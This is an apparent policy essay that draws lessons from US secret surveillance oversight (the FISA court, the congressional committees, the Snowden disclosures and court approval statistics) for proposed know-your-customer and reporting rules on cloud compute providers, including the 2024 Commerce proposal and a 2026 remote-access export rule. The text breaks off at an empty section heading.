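# Lessons from secret surveillance oversight for reporting by cloud compute providers

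## The bodies that oversee secret surveillance and what the 2013 disclosures showed

Intelligence agencies in the United States run surveillance programmes that the public cannot see. Since the 1970s, a handful of official bodies have inspected those programmes on the public's behalf. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the surveillance court) rules on government requests to collect intelligence. The Senate and the House of Representatives each have an intelligence committee that supervises the agencies and drafts laws for them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the Privacy Board), a much newer body, reviews counterterrorism programmes and gives advice. All of them work largely in secret. For decades, outsiders had little evidence of how well this oversight worked beyond the overseers' own assurances. That changed in June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents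 that Edward Snowden had copied while working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

### The 1978 bargain

A scandal led to the creation of both the surveillance court and the Senate committee. In 1973 the Senate's Watergate investigators learned that the executive branch had used intelligence agencies for domestic operations of doubtful legality. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists for more than a decade, in breach of its charter. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, chaired the investigation. In 16 months his committee, known as the Church Committee, interviewed about 800 witnesses and examined 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study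 Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*.

The committee found programmes the public had not heard of. Under SHAMROCK, telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since 1945. Under MINARET, the NSA picked out messages that mentioned Americans on its watch lists. The FBI's COINTELPRO set out to disrupt and discredit people the bureau considered a threat to the social order, and its targets included Martin Luther King, Jr., the movement against the Vietnam War and elected officials. The committee concluded that the agencies had undermined citizens' rights mainly because nobody had applied the Constitution's checks and balances to them. It blamed no single party or president. The Republican vice-chairman, John Tower, agreed that there had been excesses and that Congress and the courts should be more involved, but he warned against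 restricting the president unnecessarily on national security.

In 1972, the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, forbids surveillance for domestic security unless a judge approves it (Donohue, 2021, *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*). The justices did not decide what the rule should be for foreign powers and their agents. Congress set that rule in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which passed the House 246 to 128 and the Senate 95 to 1, according to Maranzani's history of the surveillance court for History.com.

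The Act allowed secret surveillance subject to secret oversight. The government could wiretap someone inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence, and in most cases never tell that person, if a judge sitting in secret first found probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent and was using the phone line or other facility to be tapped. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected the Act to permit some wiretaps that officials had been reluctant to attempt while the law was unclear, and expected its safeguards to prevent the old abuses from recurring.

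Many legislators were uneasy about a court that would hear only the government. *What Went Wrong With the FISA Court* (Goitein and Patel 2015), a critical study for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes how the bill's supporters responded by pointing to ordinary search warrants, which judges also grant in private after hearing only the police. Laurence Silberman, then a law professor, replied that an ordinary warrant usually leads to a trial, where the defendant can challenge the search, whereas most targets of intelligence surveillance would never learn of it. Congress partly addressed his objection by requiring the government to notify a defendant before using evidence from such surveillance in court. This did not help people who were never prosecuted, so for most targets, the secret court would provide the only judicial review.

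### Who the overseers are and what they can do

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven judges, all working federal trial judges chosen by the Chief Justice of the United States. They serve part-time for up to seven years and take turns sitting for a week in Washington. According to the court's own description of its procedure, the government first submits a draft application. A staff lawyer examines the draft, questions the government about it and writes an analysis for the judge on duty. If the judge holds a hearing, it is *ex parte*, meaning that only the government appears. The judge therefore sees what the government files and whatever questions from the judge or the staff bring out. Since 2015, the judge has also been able to appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance, and should normally do so when a case raises a new or significant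 question of law.

A judge on the court can refuse an application, narrow it, shorten its duration or attach reporting conditions. The court's orders bind the government and the phone and internet companies that carry them out, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. Companies can contest some orders before the same court. The Chief Justice also selects the three judges of the Court of Review, which hears appeals.

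The intelligence committees are made up of elected politicians chosen by the party leaders in each chamber. The Senate created its committee on 19 May 1976 by 72 votes to 22, and gave it a power no earlier committee had held, a say over both the agencies' laws and their budgets (Kaiser 1978, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The House followed in 1977. The law requires the executive branch to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of its intelligence activities, and Congress also receives copies of the surveillance court's significant opinions. The committees can summon officials, demand documents and hold hearings, most of them closed. They cannot order an agency to stop an activity. They need the rest of Congress to change the law or withhold money, and the other members usually know far less about the programme.

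The Privacy Board has five members, whom the president appoints to six-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party. Congress created the board in 2004 on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, and made it an independent agency in 2007. The independent board was slow to start, and the Senate did not confirm its first full-time chairman until May 2013, a month before the Snowden story broke. Within its counterterrorism remit, the board has a right to see the classified records of any executive agency and to interview the agency's staff. It publishes as much of its findings as secrecy rules permit, but it can only make recommendations. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members, which led to a dispute over how secure members are in office.

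### Section 215, Section 702 and two kinds of data

The Snowden documents mainly concerned two legal provisions, and the difference between them depends on the distinction between metadata and content. Content is the substance of a communication, such as the words spoken on a call or the text of an e-mail. Metadata is information about the communication, such as which number called which, when and for how long. For rented computers, metadata would include who the customer is and how many chips ran for how many days, and content would be the customer's programs and files. American law protects content more strongly, but metadata can also be revealing. A list of calls may show that someone has been talking to an oncologist or a reporter, even if nobody listened to the calls.

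Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered records, grew out of a modest provision of 1998. As Donohue explains, investigators of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had been unsure whether the FBI could obtain the bomber's rental records for a truck and a storage locker, so Congress let the bureau ask the surveillance court for records from transport companies, hotels, storage firms and vehicle-rental firms. The FBI had to give specific facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power, and it obtained one order in three years. After the attacks of 2001, Section 215 widened the provision to cover any "tangible things" from any business, and Congress later settled on a looser test, under which the records had to be relevant to an authorised investigation. The law still appeared to cover only particular records for particular cases, but from 2006 until 2015 the government used it to collect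 the phone records of most Americans in bulk. The surveillance court had secretly accepted a reading of the word "relevant" that allowed this.

Section 702 allowed the agencies to collect the contents of communications. It grew out of STELLARWIND, which President George W. Bush's administration started after the 2001 attacks and ran entirely outside the 1978 Act. STELLARWIND collected both metadata and the contents of some calls and internet messages. From 2004 the Justice Department began moving parts of it under the surveillance court's authority, but they did not fit the Act well because Congress had written it for individual targets. In 2008 Congress amended the Act to add Section 702, which let the agencies target foreigners whom they reasonably believed to be abroad without a separate court order for each person, and compel American communications companies to help.

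The law set up a yearly review in place of individual warrants. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the surveillance court, together with written rules on how analysts choose targets, how long they keep information about Americans and when they may search what they have collected. The court decides whether the rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, but does not rule on individual targets. Americans are never lawful targets under Section 702, but when an American writes to or phones a foreign target, the agencies collect that exchange too. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, puts the number of foreign targets at hundreds of thousands a year, and reports the government's statement that information from the programme supports more than 60% of the daily intelligence briefing for the president.

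Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, renewed it several times, and then let it lapse on 12 June 2026. Collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, and that the surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last day as 17 March 2027. In late November Congress was still fighting over renewal, particularly over whether officials should need a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' communications.

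### June 2013

Before Snowden, the public could see very little of this. By Donohue's count, only six opinions and one order of the surveillance court became public between 1978 and 2012, although the court had issued more than 14,000 orders by 2001.

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published an order that the court had issued in April to Verizon Business Network Services, a Verizon subsidiary. It required the company to give the NSA, every day for about three months, the records of all calls on its systems that began or ended in the United States, including local calls. The records showed the numbers at both ends, the time and the duration of each call, but not what people said or the subscribers' names. The order named no suspect and forbade the company to tell its customers. The next day Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said that as far as she knew it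 was a routine renewal of a seven-year-old arrangement. The same day, the Guardian and the Washington Post described PRISM, the part of the Section 702 programme through which the NSA obtained e-mails, chats and stored files from large American internet companies. Snowden identified himself as the source three days later.

President Obama and senior intelligence officials defended the programmes partly by saying that the surveillance court had approved them. That defence started a public argument about a court that only specialists had known. People wanted to know what the government had told the court before it approved the collection of nearly everyone's phone records, and how closely the court had examined the request. The Congressional Research Service (2014) observed that many had come to question whether the existing means of reviewing intelligence work were effective, and that proposals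 for reform concerned the court's procedures as well as the underlying powers.

The government then began to declassify opinions and orders under pressure from lawsuits and Congress. By early 2021, 88 opinions and 288 orders were public. For anyone trying to judge secret oversight, these releases are at least as useful as the leaked documents, because they contain the overseers' side of the exchange. A reader can compare what an agency told the court with what it later admitted, or with what officials and legislators were saying in public at the time. Donohue cites a November 2009 order about the phone records. The NSA had been sending its search results to an e-mail list of 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the training that the court required. Nobody outside the government could have known about the rule or the breach in 2009.

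The public record is incomplete. Officials decide what to release and black out passages in much of it, and violations that no one reported to the court will not appear in its opinions. The record also supports different views of the surveillance court, with critics citing the programmes it approved and defenders citing passages in which its judges rebuke the NSA and impose new limits. Even so, few secret institutions have left outsiders this much evidence to check.

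Governments now want another set of private companies to report on their customers. Several American proposals would require cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, to verify who is renting large amounts of it and, in some cases, to tell the government. Officials would probably keep many of those reports confidential, which raises the question of whether oversight would work any better than it has for secret surveillance.

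## What compute know-your-customer rules ask of cloud providers

A compute know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires companies that rent out computing power to find out who is renting it. The name comes from banking, where such rules are decades old. It covers four separate duties, and a given rule may contain one or more of them.

A provider may have to identify its customers by collecting details such as a name and a source of payment and checking them against some evidence. It may have to keep those details for a set time. It may have to report to the government, without being asked, whenever a customer or a computing job fits a description in the rule. It may also have to refuse service by turning a customer away or closing an account.

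Record-keeping and reporting rules differ mainly in who holds the information. If a rule requires only identification and record-keeping, the files stay with the provider, and an official who wants one has to ask for it, usually with a subpoena or court order. A reporting duty gives the government its own collection, which officials can later search for reasons nobody had in mind when the reports came in. A customer that loses its account knows at once and can complain or sue, but one that its provider has reported may never find out unless the rule provides for notice. Without notice, it is no better placed than most targets of intelligence surveillance.

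### What a provider can see without opening a customer's files

Cloud providers generally bill by the machine and the hour, so they already record how many chips of which model a customer rented, for how long, and who paid. Their engineers also track how busy the machines are and how much data moves between them, to plan capacity and catch faults. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a legal analysis in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, found that the leading providers monitor usage for performance, resource management and security. Lu found no public sign that they look into the details of the models their customers train.

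*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, argues that this kind of metadata is enough to estimate how much computing a job consumed and what type of job it was.

A provider can estimate how much computation a customer used mostly by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the rental time. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. Each H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so together they could perform at most about 5 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of the maximum, a plausible figure for a large training run, the total would be about 2 × 10^25. The invoice alone leaves some doubt, because the chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. That raises the maximum to just above 10^26 operations, the level at which one American reporting duty would have begun. A provider can narrow the range by also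 logging how heavily the customer used the chips.

A cloud provider can often tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one from the volume and timing of network traffic, without reading any of it. Training a large model uses thousands of chips together for weeks. The chips exchange intermediate results in regular bursts over a fast internal network and send relatively little to the outside world. When a company runs a finished model for its users, smaller groups of chips work separately, and requests and answers travel over the internet in volumes that rise and fall with the users' daily activity.

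These estimates are harder to make when customers try to defeat them. A customer can split a job between providers so that each sees only part of it, or pad its traffic to disguise training, though padding slows the training. It is also hard to tell a model's purpose from metadata. A model built to find software flaws so that engineers can fix them could look identical on the network to a model of the same size built to exploit those flaws.

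To learn more, a provider would have to look at the customer's data or code, much of which it cannot access. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption for stored data, and Lu describes arrangements that let customers keep the keys. All three also offer "confidential computing", which protects data during processing by isolating the work in hardware that the provider's staff cannot read. Amazon's engineers, for example, maintain such machines through a short list of permitted commands, none of which gives access to customer data. A rule that made providers report on the contents of these jobs might therefore force them to build decryption tools that they have promised customers not to build.

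### From hackers to frontier models

The first American measure was Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued on 19 January 2021. It dealt with foreign hackers who worked from rented American servers, and it had little to do with AI. According to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, such hackers stole data and spied through rented machines, then moved quickly to new ones. They could also rent through foreign resellers, who might not track their customers' identities. The order told the department to propose rules that would make American providers verify their foreign customers and keep records. It also allowed the Commerce Secretary to restrict access for people or countries linked to serious abuse.

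The department asked for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Most supported some form of verification, although some commenters predicted that competent hackers would get around it. Providers had no uniform verification practice and normally asked new customers for an e-mail address and a means of payment.

Janet Egan and Heim brought the idea to AI in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the government set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and revise it as the technology changed. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report any who were high-risk. One of their arguments was that export controls on chips are imprecise. An exporter cannot easily take back a chip it has sold, while a cloud provider can limit how much a customer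 uses and suspend access at any time. A KYC scheme would also close a gap in the export controls, under which a company barred from buying advanced chips could still rent them.

Later that month President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which turned part of this into policy. It required the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the duty would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a single very large cluster of connected machines.

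### The January 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two orders in a proposal of 29 January 2024. The proposal contained all four duties and remains the most detailed plan for compute KYC that the US government has published.

The proposal covered American providers and their American resellers, but not foreign subsidiaries. It defined their services broadly, as rented processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run their own software. This included free trials and services that speed up the delivery of web pages or hide a user's IP address. Providers would therefore have had to identify many customers whose work had nothing to do with AI, including people renting a single small server.

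Each provider would write a customer identification programme suited to its business. At a minimum, it would have to collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. This would include American customers, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign until it has asked. The provider would then have to verify the identities of only its foreign customers and any foreign individual who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer or exercised substantial control over it.

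Providers could choose their own methods, as long as they had a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. For failed checks, each provider's programme had to set out when to refuse an account, when to allow access under closer monitoring, when to close an account, and how a legitimate customer could resolve the problem. The bureau decided against requiring national identification numbers because it considered this unduly burdensome and unnecessary. It left open, and asked for comments on, whether providers should have to delete the information they had gathered on accounts that turned out to be purely American. This would be a large set of records about people the rule was not aimed at.

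Providers would keep their verification records for two years after a customer last used the account or closed it, so that investigators could obtain them if the account came under suspicion. Only employees and outsiders with a need to know would have access. This part of the scheme resembles the older method of investigation, in which a company holds the records and the authorities obtain them when they have a case.

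Each provider would certify to the Commerce Department every year that its programme complied with the rule and that it had updated the programme for new services and threats. It would also state how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer and what it did each time. The department could inspect a provider's written programme and point out shortcomings. The bureau asked for views on whether to require audits and whether to approve the programmes itself, but proposed neither. Under the proposal, officials would have relied heavily on providers' own accounts of their compliance.

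American providers had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran equivalent programmes. If the department asked for a copy of a reseller's programme, the provider had ten days to supply it. If evidence showed that a reseller was not following its programme, the provider had to end the relationship within 30 days.

A provider would have to tell the department when it knew that a foreign person's transaction could allow that person to train an AI model of the kind described in Executive Order 14110. The report would include the customer's identifying details and disclose the training run, and no court order would be needed. The Commerce Secretary would decide which technical conditions brought a model within the definition and publish each version in the Federal Register as a binding interpretation. The public could then have read how officials understood the rule, whereas it could not read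 the surveillance court's interpretation of the word "relevant".

Lu considers this definition the weakest part of the draft. Most compute rules depend only on whether a job exceeds a certain size, which a provider can work out from its own logs. The draft's definition also depended on a model's capabilities, including whether it could help find software vulnerabilities or produce disinformation, but the draft didn't explain how anyone would establish that. A purely numerical definition would have solved much of the problem. The bureau suggested that its technical conditions might include the amount of computing used in training, but it had not committed to using that measure alone.

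The requirement to refuse service came mainly from what the first executive order called special measures. After investigating and consulting other departments, the Secretary could forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a foreign country from which many hackers operated. The Secretary had to consider the harm to legitimate business and publish the reasons, and the measure would take effect 30 days later. Violations of the rule could bring civil or criminal penalties under the law on economic emergencies.

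### What became of the earlier rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports and the rules for foreign resellers. He left in place Executive Order 13984, which he had issued four years earlier and which was the basis for the identification programmes, the records and the special measures. Lu still described the proposal as a draft in the autumn of 2025. The November 2026 rule on remote access did not complete the proposal, because that rule amends the export regulations and the proposal belonged to a separate part of the Commerce Department's rules.

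Another Biden-era measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of government. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and put new controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. According to the trade-law notice *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the bureau announced on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The formal rescission took another eighteen months. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies spent that time unsure whether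 parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied.

### Renting the chips that export rules withhold

While these schemes stalled, a gap in export law grew more important. Export controls cover the movement of goods, software and technology, but the bureau concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that they did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip without a licence could therefore rent time on the same chip in another country.

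In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly bring remote access under the export-control statute. The same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms on which the bureau considers licences to sell certain chips to China. Under the text filed with the Federal Register, one condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to them. This is an awkward safeguard against misuse by other Chinese organisations, because it relies on the buyer in China to do the screening.

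By August the bureau was reviewing how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the review to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that had drawn attention to this loophole.

### The rule in force since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while the government collects comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau normally writes export rules, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes both the drafting and the direction of this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

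The central requirement is that a company must have a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they will go into a data centre providing a "significant" volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company cannot escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts.

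A data-centre operator in Japan that bought its chips with no Chinese customers in mind, for example, must get a licence if it later rents enough of them to a company based in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. Operators that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions.

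Under the rule, chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres should carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. For a data centre, this amounts to a KYC duty. It is demanding because a customer registered in Singapore may be a subsidiary of a company in Beijing. Export regulations also require parties to controlled transactions to keep records, generally for five years.

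The reporting condition in the new rule is much narrower than the one proposed in 2024. The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive chips there without that licence if the exporter, or whoever passes the chips on, files reports. The government will learn about some tenants when operators apply for licences, but the rule creates no general system for reporting who rents computing power or what they train.

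The licence requirement also appears to leave data centres inside the United States largely unaffected. It applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese company that rents American chips in Virginia does not obviously trigger it. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, without counting a shortcut that skips zeros, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It therefore takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each.

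This is a low threshold by the standards of frontier AI. At 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations named in Executive Order 14110 of 2023. But the order's figure counts the operations in a single training run, while TPP measures the capacity a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. This is an advantage for privacy, because a provider can determine that capacity from the rental contract without monitoring the job.

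The rule loses some of that advantage by exempting "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. It can accept the customer's description or look for evidence in the traffic, but a company that wanted to train a large model on exempt chips would have a strong incentive to describe the work as recommendation.

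Counting is also harder than it looks, because the limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether their sites count as linked and whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest. The firm also calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, which is understandable given the bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

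### What law protects the records

The Fourth Amendment only weakly protects the kind of information a provider collects for billing. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records held by the bank, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it took the same view of the telephone numbers a person dials. Under this third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a business take the risk that the business will pass it to the government. The government relied on *Smith* to defend bulk collection of phone records under Section 215.

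The Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held, by five votes to four, that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of records showing where a person's mobile phone has been. These records give a detailed picture of someone's life, and nobody with a phone can realistically avoid creating them. The majority called its decision narrow, did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and said it was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security.

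Chip-hours and payment details look closer to bank records than to a map of someone's movements. A company chooses to rent a thousand chips, and the invoice reveals more about its business plans than about anyone's private life. Lu accepts that the third-party doctrine may leave such usage metrics with little protection. The argument for extending *Carpenter* would be stronger for a detailed log of everything a small customer did online, particularly under a rule as broad as the 2024 proposal, which covered ordinary users' internet addresses. But many of the customers are foreigners abroad, and the Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that a foreigner without substantial ties to the United States could not invoke the Fourth Amendment against a search of property abroad.

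The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process or another recognised exception. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as names and means of payment. A rule requiring automatic reports would have to be reconciled with the Act. The government also has ways to obtain information without a reporting rule. A 2024 amendment widened the class of companies that it can compel to assist under Section 702, possibly to include data centres.

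Lu is mainly concerned with rules that go beyond usage metrics to the customer's own data. The Fourth Amendment does not normally apply to a private company's search, but it can if the company is acting as an agent of the government. Courts have decided when a company is acting as one mostly in cases about images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. For that reason, a federal appeals court held in 2020 that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files. Lu concludes by the same reasoning that the 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents, because they would have had to report training they knew about but not search for it.

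That conclusion may not hold. The proposal's penalties covered a provider that failed to report a transaction it "knows or should know" about. A cautious provider might well start inspecting its customers' work to avoid those penalties, which would make it harder to argue that it was looking for its own business reasons. Appeals courts also disagree about automatic screening. Two have held that officials went beyond the private search when they opened files that a computer had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others have allowed it. If the stricter view applied to computing jobs, officials might need a warrant to examine a job that only an automated system had flagged.

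Lu also argues that customers who encrypt their data keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in it even when it is stored on someone else's machine, much as they would in the contents of a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, arguing that the Fourth Amendment controls whether the government may obtain something, and that encryption affects only whether the government can understand what it has obtained. Lu notes that the courts have not settled whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in data they store in the cloud.

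Providers could object on their own behalf under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Lu expects courts to accept a duty to disclose routine facts, such as the processing power a customer used or the length of a training run. Lu thinks a duty to write decryption software would probably fail, because courts have treated computer code as a form of expression. A duty to report subjective assessments falls somewhere between the two. The 2024 proposal could have required providers to report both measurements, such as the use of 10,000 chips for 60 days, and opinions about a customer, such as a judgment that its model is potentially useful to hackers.

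## Deference: whether a court that hears one side can refuse

Under the January 2024 proposal, cloud providers would have reported certain customers to the Commerce Department without a judge's involvement. One safeguard would be to require officials to persuade a judge first. Officials would presumably not warn the customer, so the judge would hear only the government's side. The surveillance court has worked roughly this way since 1979, and critics have long doubted whether it can refuse the government's requests.

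People who make that argument often confuse one-sided (*ex parte*) hearings with deference, which means accepting another body's judgement of fact or law without testing it independently. A judge who hears only the police can still be sceptical and send them away for better evidence. Deference also occurs in hearings with both sides present, for instance when a judge accepts an official's word that releasing a document would endanger national security. Adding a second lawyer makes a hearing less one-sided, but it may do little to make the judge less deferential.

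### How an application reaches a judge

Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described the process in his *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. The government submits a "read copy", a near-final draft without the officials' signatures, normally at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff attorney analyzes the draft's weaknesses. The judge reads the analysis and forms a preliminary view, which the attorney passes on to the government.

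The government can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing to argue against a condition, file the application unchanged, or give up. Only the signed, final version counts as an application in the Justice Department's yearly statistics. The court keeps the attorney's analysis and the judge's notes, so a different judge handling a renewal can see the first judge's concerns.

The legal staff therefore do part of the work that an opposing lawyer would do. In 2013 they spoke to government lawyers every day and met them anywhere from once or twice a month to two or three times a week. Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that this contact could also look like a court cooperating too closely with the lawyers who appear before it. Both views have some merit. The staff work for the judge and have good reason to find mistakes, but they help the government repair an application, whereas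 an opposing lawyer would argue that it should fail.

### The rubber-stamp argument

The court refuses almost none of the government's requests, and critics often conclude that it cannot be examining them properly. They assume that officials who make thousands of requests must sometimes ask for more than the law allows, and that a court that examined the requests properly would refuse the ones that did.

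Conor Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014) gives the figures usually cited. Between 1979 and 2012 the government made 33,900 requests to the court and the judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Some lawyers with judicial experience shared the public's suspicion of this rate. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Rubber Stamp, Not A Court* (2013) quotes Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, who called faith in the court "dramatically misplaced". She argued that judges had already weakened the Fourth Amendment in ordinary police cases and would presumably weaken it further in national security cases. She also distrusted how the court's judges were chosen.

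The figures are correct, and officials probably do overreach sometimes, but it doesn't follow that a strict court would refuse many requests. Clarke argues that it wouldn't, because officials choose which requests to file. A losing application wastes time and embarrasses lawyers who must face the same judges again. After 33,900 requests, those lawyers have a good idea of how the court will treat the next one, and when they are unsure, the court usually tells them before they file.

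Suppose officials draft 100 applications in a year. Seventy are sound, twenty lack facts that officials could supply, and ten are hopeless. If the court is strict, its staff warn the government about the thirty defective drafts. Officials supply the missing facts in twenty cases, drop the ten hopeless ones and file the remaining ninety, and the judges approve them all. If the court is lax, officials file all 100 as drafted and the judges approve them all. Both courts approve 100% of the applications filed, although the strict one has prevented ten unlawful wiretaps.

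Other one-sided proceedings fit this explanation. Clarke found that judges approved 99.93% of the 50,419 ordinary criminal wiretaps that state and federal agencies requested between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let the police delay telling the person searched. Walton noted in his letter that judges had authorised all but five of 13,593 ordinary wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012, which he said was a higher approval rate than his own court's. Over Clarke's longer period, the wiretap approval rate is lower than that court's, but only by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

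The comparison with ordinary wiretaps doesn't show that the surveillance court is strict enough, because judges might be too lenient with those as well. Clarke accepts this but says the complaint would then apply to one-sided hearings in general, and that critics should explain why they single out one court. One good answer is Silberman's 1978 objection. Most people under intelligence surveillance never get a trial at which to challenge it, so an error by the first judge is much more likely to stand.

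### Counting the changes instead

The number of applications that the court changes might be more informative than the number it refuses. In October 2013, Walton (2013) sent Congress such a count for July through September. The court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted, either to the information the government provided or to the powers granted. The official statistics had missed most of these changes. According to Lawfare, the government reported 1,588 requests for the whole of 2013, of which the court modified 34, or about 2%.

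Walton qualified his figure, writing that the exchanges were mostly informal, so it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO, a technology magazine, that the data was "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was pushing back against. The quarter of applications that changed might have lost important powers or only gained a paragraph of explanation.

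The share of changed applications also depends on how good the drafts are. In the invented example, officials facing the strict court would eventually stop drafting the ten hopeless applications and include the missing facts in the other twenty from the start. The strict court would then have nothing to change and would again look the same as the lax one.

Congress has since required better figures. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes a yearly count that includes drafts the government abandoned after learning that the judge would not approve them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported both its own count and the courts' count for 2025. The department counted 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, of which judges refused none and modified the orders in eight. The courts counted 257 proposed applications,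 of which judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

So, depending on when one starts counting, the court refused nothing in 2025, or it changed or refused 39% of what the government proposed. For the same kinds of application in 2024, the share changed or refused was about 26%, according to figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The increase may reflect stricter judges or worse drafts. A 2024 law also required applications to contain more, which gave the court more to correct.

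Even the better count is hard to interpret, because a modification can be a shorter order, a narrower description of the target or an additional reporting duty. The count leaves out cases in which the government only added facts at the court's request, though Walton's 24.4% would have included many of them. The count is good evidence that the judges and their staff read the applications and act on what they find, but much weaker evidence about whether they resist the government on questions that matter to it.

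### Three refusals

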